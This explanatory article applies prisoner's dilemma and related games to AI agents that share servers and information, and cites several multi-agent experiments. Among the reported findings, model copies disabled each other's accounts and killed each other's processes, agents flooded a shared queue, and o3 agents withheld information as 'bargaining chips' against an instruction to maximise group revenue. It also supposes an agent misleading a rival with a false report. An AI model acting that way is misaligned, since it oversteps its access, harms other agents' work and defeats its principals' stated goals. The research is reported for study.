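# Prisoner's dilemma models of cooperation among AI agents that share tasks, resources and schedules

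## What is a prisoner's dilemma, and what do its payoffs mean for AI agents?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two parties does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if neither had. The model comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Social scientists have used it to think about problems such as arms control, pollution and vaccination. It also fits some situations among AI agents (AI systems that pursue an objective by choosing actions over several steps), now that such agents work on the same code and wait for the same machines.

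Suppose two coding agents, A and B, test their changes on one server. Each can restrain its use by submitting every test job once and waiting its turn, or expand its use by submitting many copies of every job so that one runs sooner. An agent's payoff is the number that ranks an outcome for that agent, which here is how many of its changes get through testing in an hour. If both agents restrain their use, each gets 3 changes through. If only A expands, its copies crowd out B's jobs, and A gets 5 changes through while B gets none. If both expand, the server runs duplicates for most of the hour, and each agent gets 1 change through. Each cell in the table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

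| | B restrains | B expands |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A expands** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call restraint "cooperating" and expansion "defecting". If one agent defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets the temptation payoff, T = 5, and the cooperator gets the sucker payoff, S = 0. Each agent gets the reward, R = 3, if both cooperate, or the punishment, P = 1, if both defect. These numbers are invented but conventional.

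### Why both agents expand

Agent A does not know what B will do, so it considers both cases. If B restrains itself, A is in the left-hand column, where it gets 3 changes by restraining itself and 5 by expanding. If B expands, A is in the right-hand column, where it gets 0 by restraining itself and 1 by expanding. Expanding is therefore a dominant action for A, meaning that it gives A a higher payoff than the alternative whatever the others do. The table is symmetric, so expanding is dominant for B too.

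According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs. A doesn't need to predict what B will do or know what B wants. A promise from B doesn't help by itself, because even if A is certain that B will hold back, A still chooses between payoffs of 5 and 3.

Looking for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone, leads to the same result. If both agents restrain themselves, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by expanding. If only one restrains itself, it can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by expanding too. If both expand, an agent that pulls back alone drops from 1 to 0, so this is the only equilibrium.

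That cell is also the only one in the table that is worse for both agents than some other cell. Each gets 1 there but would get 3 if both held back, and the server handles 2 changes an hour instead of 6. Neither agent has made a mistake given its own payoffs, and better reasoning about the same table would not help either of them.

In a single round, only the order of the payoffs matters, and in a prisoner's dilemma that order is T > R > P > S. An agent with payoffs of 500, 3, 2 and −40 would face the same choice, but changing the order would make it a different game.

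### Where the game came from

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute then studying military strategy. In January 1950 they had two colleagues play 100 consecutive rounds for pennies. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reproduces the stakes, which differed between the players. One player's T, R, P and S were 1, ½, 0 and −1 cents, and the other's were 2, 1, ½ and −1. If both had defected in every round, they would have earned nothing and 50 cents respectively, compared with 50 cents and a dollar if both had always cooperated. They actually earned 40 and 65 cents, a total about midway between the totals for those two outcomes.

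Flood and Dresher took this as evidence that people do not settle on the Nash equilibrium, and Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, proposed a "split-the-difference principle" to supplement the theory. John Nash objected that a hundred rounds between the same two people make one long game, in which each player can react to the other's earlier moves. His objection has held up better than their interpretation, so the first experiment on the prisoner's dilemma did not test the single-round argument above.

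A few months later, the mathematician Albert Tucker made up a story about two suspects in separate cells to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. In the version told in *Prisoners of Reason* (Amadae, 2015), a suspect who confesses while the other stays silent goes free, and the silent one serves ten years. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. Tucker titled his May 1950 handout "A Two-Person Dilemma" (Rasmusen, 2005), and the name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957, in a textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. The letters T, R, P and S come from Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah's book *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1965). Many authors also require R to be at least the average of T and S, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names after Rapoport, Chammah and the political scientist Robert Axelrod. On the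 test server that average is 2.5, which is less than R, so two agents that took turns flooding the queue would do worse than two that never flooded it.

### What the numbers can stand for

The analysis so far depends on the payoffs, and someone has to decide what they count. Amadae objects that this decision largely determines the result. In the standard story, the prisoners care only about their own jail time. A prisoner who thinks as a member of a team sees that the pair does better by staying silent, and so stays silent.

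The usual reply is that payoffs need not be selfish. They can represent any goal, so a prisoner who cares about the other's sentence has different payoffs and is playing a different game. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) take this reasoning to its conclusion in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, arguing that there is nothing to do except defect in a true prisoner's dilemma, and that agents with better means of cooperating would not be in one. The reply works better for goals than for promises and rules, which Amadae also has in mind, because promises and rules concern how someone acts rather than how things turn out. A strict rule against duplicate jobs removes the second row of the table from an agent's options without making the agent value 5 changes less than 3.

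Nobody can look up a human prisoner's payoffs, but there are at least three places to look for an AI agent's, and they may give different values.

One reading is that an agent's payoff is the score named in its instructions. If the prompt tells agent A to get as many of its own changes through testing as possible, the payoffs in the table above follow directly. Anyone with access to the prompt can check this reading, but an agent may not do what the prompt asks.

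A payoff can also mean the reward that shaped the agent in training. In reinforcement learning, a program or a human rater scores an agent's attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the underlying model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. This reward matters because of the habits it leaves behind, even if the agent no longer receives it at work. Suppose a developer trained an agent alone on a private machine and rewarded it for every change that passed. Flooding the queue would never have harmed another agent, so the training would have given the agent no reason to avoid it. Only testing can show whether such a habit carries over to a busy server, so the training reward is a weaker guide to behaviour than it may look. Outsiders also seldom know what the reward was.

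The last reading is the interest of the agent's principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for. This is the reading to use when judging whether an outcome is good or bad for anybody. It is often the hardest to quantify, because a company that wants its changes tested also wants low bills and a server that stays up.

Whether an action counts as a defection can depend on how we interpret the payoffs. Suppose one company runs both agents and cares only about the total number of tested changes. A acts and the server responds exactly as before, but the payoff is now that total.

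| Outcome | A's own count | Both agents' count |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 6 |
| A alone expands | 5 | 5 |
| B alone expands | 0 | 5 |
| Both expand | 1 | 2 |

If A values only its own payoff, it gains from expanding whatever the other agent does. Its payoff rises from 3 to 5 if the other agent holds back, and from 0 to 1 if the other agent expands. If A values the joint payoff, restraint is the dominant action, because expanding lowers the total from 6 to 5 in the first case and from 5 to 2 in the second. An agent that floods the queue is therefore defecting if it values only its own payoff, but making a mistake if it values the total.

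Experiments with current techniques have the same ambiguity. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a language model a set of tasks, each of which required pieces of information that other copies held. An agent could send a piece without penalty and still keep it. The prompt told every agent to "maximize the system's overall revenue". Withholding a piece doesn't change an agent's own revenue, but it lowers the system's revenue, which is the score that every agent, including the one withholding, was told to maximize. An agent therefore has no temptation to withhold, whether its payoff is its own revenue or the system's.

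Some of the eight models, all from 2025, withheld anyway. Groups of OpenAI's o3 completed 17 per cent of the tasks that a simple policy of asking, sharing and submitting achieved. Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95 per cent, so it could evidently do the work. When a program made every request and the agents only had to answer, o3 reached 15 per cent, which places the failure in sending what was requested. A competitive habit from training might explain this, but the experiment compared finished models and did not vary their training. It does show that unhelpful behaviour doesn't prove there is a prisoner's dilemma, since these agents failed to cooperate even though they gained nothing by it.

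### One principal or several

When one principal deploys several agents on a joint task, it can give them the same objective, which is rarely possible with people. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, stress that the objectives must be identical, not just symmetric. Two agents that each want a prize for themselves are rivals with symmetric objectives, while two that can only win it as a team have identical ones. Agents with identical objectives can still fail to fit their actions together, which Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination, but neither can gain at the other's expense. They reserve the word "conflict" for failures among agents whose objectives differ, a category that includes the prisoner's dilemma.

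Sourbut and colleagues make the contrast precise with two payoff tables for every situation, one for the agents and one for their principals. A control problem exists when an agent does not act on its principal's preferences. A cooperation problem exists when the agents reach a bad result together even though each serves its principal well. Either problem can arise on the test server. If one company owns both agents but scores each agent on its own count, only the agents' table is a prisoner's dilemma. The company has created a control problem, which it can fix by scoring both agents on their combined total.

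If two companies share the server and each wants only its own changes tested, the principals' payoff table is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Perfectly faithful agents will then get each company 1 change when each could have had 3. Neither company can fix this alone, because if only one tells its agent to hold back, that company gets 0. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss in such games can be arbitrarily close to the full difference between the principals' ideal and worst results, even with faithful and competent agents. On the server, each company loses 2 changes out of a range of 5, or 40 per cent. With payoffs of 101, 100, 1 and 0, the loss would be 98 per cent.

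The number of principals is only a rough guide, however. Two self-driving cars with different owners share the main goal of avoiding a collision, which can outweigh any gain from getting ahead. Agents with a single operator can also be rivals. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), one operator set three copies of the same model to work on the same program and told each to translate it into a different programming language. The copies disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that kept killing the others' processes. Their objectives were symmetric, but only one language could win, which made them rivals.

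Defection among agents that share work takes several forms. Information hoarding is withholding information that another agent needs, as the o3 agents did, though they gained nothing by it. Resource over-use is taking more of a shared resource than is good for the group. Local optimisation is improving one's own measure of success while ignoring the harm to the rest of the system. The last two often occur together. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. This resembles the bottom right-hand cell of the server table, but the two totals don't show what an agent would have got by holding back while the rest flooded the queue. Without that number, nobody can tell whether flooding was the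 dominant action or a bad habit the agents all shared.

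## Which payoff structures make defection dominant?

On the test server, agent A does better by expanding in either column of the table. A usually doesn't know which column it is in, so let p be the probability that B restrains itself. If A expands, it gets T with probability p and P otherwise. If A restrains itself, it gets R with probability p and S otherwise. A's average gain from defecting is the difference between the two:

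gain from defecting = p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S)

This is a weighted average of T − R, the gain from defecting when the other agent cooperates, and P − S, the gain when it defects. If both are positive, A does better by defecting whatever p is. A does no better by defecting against an agent that is certain to cooperate if T − R is zero or negative, or against one that is certain to defect if P − S is. Defection is therefore strictly dominant exactly when T > R and P > S. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gain is 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so A gains between 1 and 2 changes an hour by flooding the queue.

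A prisoner's dilemma also requires that both agents do better when both cooperate than when both defect, so R > P. Without this condition, defection may be dominant and also leave both agents better off. Adding R > P to the dominance conditions, T > R and P > S, gives the full ordering T > R > P > S.

The formula uses the same p whichever action A takes. This is correct if B's choice is independent of A's, but two copies of one model reading the same prompt may tend to choose alike. If A were certain that B would make the same choice, it would compare R with P and choose restraint, which yields 3 rather than 1. Theorists of rational choice disagree about whether A should reason this way, since A's choice would be evidence about B's without causing it. The conditions here follow standard game theory in holding p fixed.

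### Ties, and the condition on T + S

Suppose the server jams completely when both agents flood the queue, so that P drops from 1 to 0 and equals S. A's gain from expanding is now 2p, which is positive unless B is certain to expand, in which case A gets nothing either way. Expanding is now only weakly dominant, meaning that its payoff is never lower than that of restraint and is sometimes higher.

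Such a game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a weak prisoner's dilemma, also has equilibria in which only one agent defects. If B floods the jammed server while A holds back, A can't gain by switching and B would lose by stopping. The encyclopedia is therefore not quite right to describe joint defection as the only equilibrium. A tie between T and R is more favorable to cooperation. If a lone flooder gets 3 changes through, the same as it would by waiting its turn, restraint by both is an equilibrium, although an agent with any doubt about the other still does better by flooding.

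The requirement that 2R exceed T + S doesn't affect dominance, because A never compares R with the average of T and S. If T rises to 7, expanding is still dominant and still leaves each agent with 1 change an hour instead of 3. Over many rounds, however, two agents that took turns expanding would now average 3.5 changes an hour each, more than the 3 they get from constant restraint. Even without agreeing on turns, they would each average about 3.08 if each expanded at random in one hour out of six.

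### The neighbouring games

Small changes to the server's payoffs can remove the dominance of defection, the dilemma, or both. The table shows four such changes.

| Game | Change on the server | T, R, P, S | Ordering | T − R | P − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | none | 5, 3, 1, 0 | T > R > P > S | 2 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | T falls to 2.5 | 2.5, 3, 1, 0 | R > T > P > S | −0.5 | 1 |
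| Chicken | P falls to −1 | 5, 3, −1, 0 | T > R > S > P | 2 | −1 |
| Harmony | T falls to 2.5 and P to −1 | 2.5, 3, −1, 0 | R > T > S > P | −0.5 | −1 |
| Deadlock | P rises to 4 | 5, 3, 4, 0 | T > P > R > S | 2 | 4 |

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. On the server, suppose a lone flooder spends so much of the hour sorting through its own duplicate results that it gets only 2.5 changes through. If p is the probability that B holds back, A's gain from flooding becomes −0.5p + (1 − p), or 1 − 1.5p, which is zero when p is two thirds. A therefore does better by holding back when it thinks p is above two thirds, and by flooding when it thinks p is below that. Mutual restraint and mutual flooding are now both equilibria.

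*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses the same values of R, P and S, varies T from 1 to 5, and notes that the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when T exceeds 3. With these payoffs, restraint has the higher expected payoff when p, the probability that the other agent also shows restraint, exceeds 1/(4 − T). This threshold rises from 50 per cent at T = 2 to 67 per cent at T = 2.5 and 91 per cent at T = 2.9. A stag hunt with T just below 3 will therefore often end in the same way as a prisoner's dilemma, even though defection isn't dominant.

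Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Suppose that the server crashes if both agents flood it, and each loses a change that had already passed. If B holds back with probability p, A's expected gain from flooding rather than holding back is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1. A gains by flooding only if p is more than one third, so A does best by doing the opposite of what B does. The game has two equilibria in which one agent floods and the other holds back, and a third in which each holds back with a probability of one third.

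Language models can come close to this kind of mixed equilibrium. In the version of chicken in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), the mixed equilibrium is to give way 90 per cent of the time, and most of the models gave way about that often. When the researchers also told the models how similar the other player was to them, most gave way even more often, and many did so every time. They tended to do this at both low and high similarity scores, though Claude, Gemini and Gemma were exceptions at low scores. The models were therefore probably not just estimating how likely the other player was to make the same choice.

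A prisoner's dilemma becomes a Harmony game when both gains from defecting are negative. This takes two changes, because T and R affect only the gain from defecting on a cooperator (T − R), while P and S affect only the gain from defecting on a defector (P − S). An agent then does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so no enforcement is needed.

In Deadlock, defection is still dominant, but there is no dilemma. Suppose the server rents extra machines once the queue is long enough, which happens only if both agents flood it. Both agents flood it, and each gets 4 changes through, more than if both had held back. Following the rule about waiting their turn would have left both worse off, though an observer who saw only that they ignored it might conclude that they were trapped. The company may still prefer that they wait, because it pays for the extra machines.

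*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models respond to these differences. A model wrote 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, such as two rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons, each fitted to one of six games. Fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 then played each scenario against a copy of themselves. On average, they reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 100 per cent of the harmony scenarios, 77 per cent of the chicken scenarios, 57 per cent of the stag hunts and 47 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemmas, individual models ranged from 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

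When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and showed the models only the payoffs, the models defected about 91 per cent of the time. The models could evidently follow the dominance argument, so failure to understand it does not explain most of their cooperation in the stories. More likely, the stories introduced other considerations, such as harm to bystanders, that the four payoffs did not include.

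### Greed and fear

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls the gain T − R greed, the motive to exploit a cooperator, and the gain P − S fear, the motive to avoid exploitation by a defector. Both terms refer only to payoff differences and don't imply that an AI agent has feelings. Greed and fear are both positive in a prisoner's dilemma, while only greed is positive in Chicken and only fear is positive in a stag hunt.

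One can distinguish fear from greed by asking whether agent A would cooperate if it knew for certain that B would. If so, A's only reason to defect is fear that B will, and better information can remove that fear. B might show A its queue, or commit itself in a way that A can check. If A would defect anyway, its motive is greed, and reassurance can't help. Someone then has to make exploiting a cooperator less profitable or joint cooperation more profitable, for example by capping the number of jobs an agent can submit, or through fines or transfers between agents.

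Protecting an agent that cooperates alone would also reduce fear, without giving A any information about B. If the server reserved enough capacity for 2 changes an hour from an agent that submitted no duplicates, S would rise from 0 to 2. When B floods, A would then do better by holding back than by flooding too. But greed would remain, so the result would be a game of chicken, in which A holds back only if it expects B to flood. The reserved capacity would prevent both agents from flooding, but would not determine which one holds back.

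Reassuring a greedy agent that the other will cooperate can do harm. In chicken, a driver who knows the other will swerve has a reason to go straight. When Cobben and colleagues let models exchange messages before playing chicken, the share of games that ended in a crash rose from 6 to 26 per cent, because models that expected the other to swerve often went straight. In a stag hunt, expecting the other player to cooperate is a reason to cooperate. A designer who adds a messaging channel without checking which game the agents are in may therefore make outcomes worse.

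Within the prisoner's dilemma, the sizes of greed and fear don't affect whether defection is dominant, but they can affect behaviour. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) varied the payoffs in three experiments with 1,993 people. Their most robust finding was that people cooperate more when R − P, the amount each player gains if both cooperate instead of both defecting, is larger. The formula for the gain from defecting doesn't include R − P, so people were evidently responding to more than their own gain from defecting.

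An older measure, Anatol Rapoport's K-index, divides R − P by T − S, which gives 0.4 on the test server. Since T − S is the sum of greed, fear and R − P, swapping the values of greed and fear would leave the index unchanged. This can mislead, as Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016) show in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*. They simulated agents on a grid that played their neighbours and then copied whichever neighbour had scored highest. Greed and fear had very different effects on how far cooperation spread, although every agent followed the same copying rule. Some temporary payoff changes also had permanent effects, because clusters of cooperators that had died out didn't return when the original payoffs were restored. These results depend on the copying rule, so they apply to AI agents only where something similar happens, for instance where operators keep replacing weaker agents with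 copies of the best performer.

### When greed equals fear

In the donation game, each agent can give up an amount c so that the other gains an amount b. Suppose an agent can spend 2 minutes tidying the test data after a run, which saves the other agent 6 minutes. An agent's payoff is the number of minutes it saves overall.

| Payoff | Formula | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation, T | b | 6 |
| Reward, R | b − c | 4 |
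| Punishment, P | 0 | 0 |
| Sucker payoff, S | −c | −2 |

Greed is b − (b − c) and fear is 0 − (−c), so both equal c. An agent that leaves the mess saves 2 minutes whatever the other does, so p drops out of the formula. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever b > c > 0. If tidying took more time than it saved, defection would still be dominant, but two agents that tidied would be worse off than two that didn't, and the game would be a deadlock. If tidying helped the agent that did it enough to make c negative, the game would be harmony.

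Stag hunt and chicken can't arise in the donation game, because each requires greed and fear to have opposite signs. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) finds the same for any direct interaction in which the effects of the two players' actions add up. This additivity makes the donation game easy to analyse, but a poor model of situations in which the value of one agent's action depends on what the other does, such as the test server. Flooding the server gains an agent 2 changes if the other holds back but only 1 if the other floods, because both agents' duplicates compete for the same machines.

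Many experiments use a donation game without naming it. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) trained simple reinforcement learners on payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus 1 point in every cell. Two learners that each maximised their own reward learned to defect every time, as expected when defection is dominant. Learners in a larger population came to cooperate when they could choose their partners, but a defector then risked losing future partners, which changes the payoffs.

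### Valuing the other agent's payoff

So far, each agent has valued only its own payoff. Suppose each also values the other's at a rate α, so that its new payoff is its own original payoff plus α times the other agent's original payoff. If α is 0.5, an agent values a change in the other agent's original payoff half as much as an equal change in its own. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) applies this new payoff to the prisoner's dilemma.

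| Payoff | With weight α | On the test server |
|---|---|---|
| T | T + αS | 5 |
| R | R + αR | 3 + 3α |
| P | P + αP | 1 + α |
| S | S + αT | 5α |

If A floods the queue while B holds back, B's count falls from 3 to 0. A subtracts 3α from its gain, so greed falls from 2 to 2 − 3α. If A floods while B is also flooding, B's count falls from 5 to 1, so fear falls from 1 to 1 − 4α. In general, greed becomes (T − R) − α(R − S), and fear becomes (P − S) − α(T − P).

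Fear reaches zero at α = 1/4 and greed at α = 2/3. Below 1/4, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and defection remains dominant even though each agent gives a little weight to the other's payoff. Between 1/4 and 2/3, the game is chicken. Above 2/3, it is harmony, and restraint is dominant.

In the middle range of partial concern, for example at α = 1/2, A gives way if it expects B to flood the queue, because if A flooded too, it would gain only 1 change and B would lose 4. But A still floods if it expects B to hold back. There are three equilibria: A floods and B gives way, B floods and A gives way, or each holds back with a probability of two thirds. Hashidate finds that this probability rises from 0 to 1 as α rises from 1/4 to 2/3.

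The original payoffs determine which game comes between the prisoner's dilemma and harmony, because the smaller of greed and fear always disappears first as α increases. If fear were larger than greed on the server, the game would become a stag hunt before it became harmony. In a donation game, greed and fear disappear together at α = c/b. For defection to stop being dominant, the agents that tidy test data would each need to value the other's time more than one third as much as their own.

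The weight can also come from a contract rather than from an agent's goals. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) consider agents that sign a binding contract to keep a share s of their own reward and give the rest away. With two agents, this has the same effect as a weight of α = (1 − s)/s. Willis and colleagues calculate the largest share that agents can keep while cooperation is still dominant. For payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 the limit is three quarters, which corresponds to α = 1/3. On the test server the limit is three fifths, so each agent would have to give away more than 40 per cent of its reward. If the agents gave away less than 20 per cent, they would still face a prisoner's dilemma.

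Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, instead measure how much of the group's total payoff must be added to each player's own payoff before the best joint outcome becomes an equilibrium. For a two-player donation game the answer is c/(b − c), which again works out to α = c/b. But a stag hunt needs no sharing by this measure, because joint cooperation is already an equilibrium. Willis and colleagues require cooperation to be dominant, so each agent in their stag hunt has to give away a third of its reward. Their standard is safer for agents that have no reason to trust each other, though Apt and Schäfer's is enough if the agents already expect cooperation.

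### Sharing the reward completely

At α = 1, each agent values the other's payoff as much as its own, so both want the highest total. Paying each agent half of the total has the same effect. The gain from defecting is then T + S − 2R if the other agent cooperates and 2P − (T + S) if it defects, so cooperation is strictly dominant exactly when 2R > T + S > 2P. The test server's payoffs meet this condition, since 6 > 5 > 2.

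Full sharing always removes the conflict between two agents, but it doesn't always make cooperation dominant. If T were 7, the total would be 7 with one agent flooding and 6 with both holding back. The agents would agree that exactly one of them should flood the queue, but they would still have to settle which one. If P were 2.8 instead of 1, the total would be 6 with both holding back, 5.6 with both flooding and only 5 with one of each. Both agents would prefer that they both hold back, but neither would want to hold back alone. In both cases the agents would still have a coordination problem, which they could solve by talking.

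A shared objective removes the incentive to defect only if it includes everything that matters to each agent. If agents share their results but each agent's effort counts only against its own payoff, an agent can again do better by leaving the work to others, as in the public goods game for larger groups. Agents can also fail to act as a shared objective requires, as the o3 agents did when they withheld information.

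### Unequal agents

Two agents on one server rarely have identical payoffs, but the conditions for dominance apply to each agent separately, so the payoffs don't have to be comparable between agents. Agent A could count changes while agent B counts minutes saved, and the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma if each agent's own four payoffs were in the required order.

Defection may be dominant for only one of the agents. Suppose A has the standard payoffs, while B gets only 2.5 changes through by flooding alone, as in the stag hunt. B would hold back if it expected A to do so. But if B knows A's payoffs and expects A to act on them, it will expect A to flood the queue, and will flood it too. Each then gets 1 change through, instead of the 3 it would get if both held back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma, because B's reason to flood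 depends on what it knows about A. An operator could fix this more easily than the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, by making restraint dominant for A alone and letting B know. Both would then hold back, whereas in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma B would go on flooding.

If B's payoffs are those of chicken instead, B gives way. A floods the queue and gets 5 changes through, and B gets none. This is A's best possible outcome, so A has no reason to want a different arrangement and the pair isn't in a dilemma, although B's principal has reason to complain. Unequal concern for others can also make one agent give way. If A gives B's payoff a weight of 1 and B gives A's a weight of 0, A holds back and B floods. The server then handles 5 changes, all of them B's, instead of the 2 it would have handled if both had flooded.

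## When does it pay an agent to withhold information?

Suppose two agents each hold a fact worth b to the other, and each must decide whether to send it without knowing what the other will do. An agent that sends its fact loses c, for instance in time. If an operator also ranks the agents against each other, the sender loses a further k for every unit the recipient gains, so its total loss from sending is c + k·b.

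| Payoff | What the agent does | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation, T | withholds and receives | b |
| Reward, R | sends and receives | b − (c + k·b) |
| Punishment, P | withholds and receives nothing | 0 |
| Sucker payoff, S | sends and receives nothing | −(c + k·b) |

This is a donation game in which rivalry adds to the cost of giving. Withholding is dominant when c + k·b is above zero, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma when c + k·b is also below b.

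If sharing information uses none of the sender's resources and the agents are not rivals, T equals R and P equals S. The sender is then indifferent between sharing and withholding, so there is no prisoner's dilemma. If an agent withholds anyway, it must have a reason that these payoffs don't include.

### An example with numbers

Coding agent A knows which test fails at random, and coding agent B knows which version of a library breaks the build. Either fact would save the other agent 10 minutes. The table shows payoffs in minutes for different values of the time it takes to write a fact down and the strength of the ranking.

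| Case | c | k | Cost of sending | T, R, P, S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no ranking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10, 10, 0, 0 | none (indifference) |
| One minute to write | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10, 9, 0, −1 | prisoner's dilemma |
| The same, mild ranking | 1 | 0.4 | 5 | 10, 5, 0, −5 | prisoner's dilemma |
| The same, full ranking | 1 | 1 | 11 | 10, −1, 0, −11 | deadlock |

Withholding is the dominant strategy even when sharing takes only one minute of writing, although an exchange would leave each agent 9 minutes better off. Mild ranking raises the gain from withholding from 1 minute to 5. Under full ranking, each agent loses whatever the other gains, so the benefits of an exchange cancel out and each agent is worse off by the minute it spent writing. Both agents then prefer mutual withholding to an exchange, even though an exchange would still save their operator 18 minutes of work.

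An operator creates full ranking by paying each agent the difference between its own score and the other's. In larger groups, ranking does less to discourage a message to a single rival. If an operator scores each of ten agents against the average of the other nine, a fact that saves one rival 10 minutes raises that average by 1.1 minutes, so k is one ninth. Two of the ten can then swap facts and each gain 7.9 minutes, at the expense of the other eight. But an agent that posts its fact for all nine others to read raises the average by the full 10 minutes. Such a ranking therefore discourages public posts much more than private swaps.

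The facts may also differ in value. Suppose that, under mild ranking, A's fact saves B 10 minutes while B's saves A only 3. By exchanging facts, A would lose the equivalent of 5 minutes and gain 3, so A prefers that both stay silent, and only B has reason to regret the silence. Ranking can even make it worthwhile to mislead. If A spends one minute writing a false report that wastes 10 minutes of B's time, A comes out ahead by the equivalent of 3 minutes.

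The idea of an information-sharing dilemma between software agents is older than language models. Mor and Rosenschein's *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* went online in 2007 but cites nothing later than 1995. It describes two programs that search the Internet for articles and agree to swap what they find. Sending an empty packet costs $1, sending a useful one costs $2, and receiving a useful one is worth $3, so the payoffs T, R, P and S are 2, 1, −1 and −2 dollars. This is the model above with b = 3, c = 1 and k = 0, minus the dollar that each program pays even for an empty packet. The paper also discusses a proposed system in which agents would remember classified ads and pass them on to other agents, though the system's designer admitted that an agent had little incentive to do so.

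### Withholding when sending is free

Yadav and colleagues designed their experiment to match the first row of the table, where the sender is indifferent. They distributed 100 pieces of information among ten copies of a model. Each agent always had two tasks, each task required four particular pieces, and a completed task earned $10,000. The agents had 20 rounds, with no limit on requests or messages, and a public directory listed who held each piece. A simple program completed 204 tasks on average by always asking, sharing and submitting. The table gives each model's output as a percentage of that figure, first unaided and then with a program doing either the asking or the answering.

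| Model | Unaided | Program asks | Program answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

More capable models did not reliably do better. Across the eight models, the correlation between output and a standard public rating of general ability was only 0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero in so small a sample.

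Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when a program made its requests and badly when it had to make them itself, so its main weakness was in requesting and submitting. The opposite was true of o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models withheld information.

That conclusion is doubtful for o3-mini. Working unaided, it answered 95 per cent of requests and reached half of the possible output. Its output fell by two thirds when a program took over the asking, which should have made the job easier. A model that withheld on purpose would presumably have done so when unaided too. The program asked every listed holder for every missing piece of information in every round, so o3-mini may have lacked the skill to keep track of the requests.

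The case against o3 is stronger because its agents wrote down their reasons. Yadav and colleagues searched for talk of withholding, leverage and bargaining in 8,807 private notes that the agents wrote before acting. They found it in 39 per cent of o3's notes, 8 per cent of GPT-5-mini's, 0.1 per cent of o3-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Another planned to wait for replies before sending anything, "so I can retain what I need".

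The second note looks like a misunderstanding, since an agent that sent a piece kept its own copy. The sample prompt in the paper's appendix instructs agents to "transfer" what others request and doesn't mention that the sender keeps a copy, although an agent could have worked this out from its own list of pieces. If an agent mistakenly expected to lose the piece and valued only its own revenue, withholding would have looked dominant. The prompt also placed the agents in a company and showed them a board with everyone's revenue in dollars, which may have encouraged the talk of trade.

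Over 20 rounds, a selfish agent surrounded by other bargainers might even have got more by holding out for a swap. That doesn't justify o3's bargaining, because o3 was told to maximise group revenue and every delay reduced it.

### Bonuses, protocols and hidden rankings

Yadav and colleagues then tested three changes separately. The first paid senders a bonus of $1,000, or 10 per cent of a task's value, for each piece they truthfully shared. The second gave agents an explicit protocol of requesting everything they needed, sending what others requested, and submitting as soon as they could. The third hid the revenue board. The table again gives output as a percentage of what the simple program achieved.

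| Model | Unaided | Bonus | Protocol | Board hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 80 | 81 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 62 | 69 | 55 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 60 | 63 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 67 | 82 | 58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 67 | 77 | 57 |
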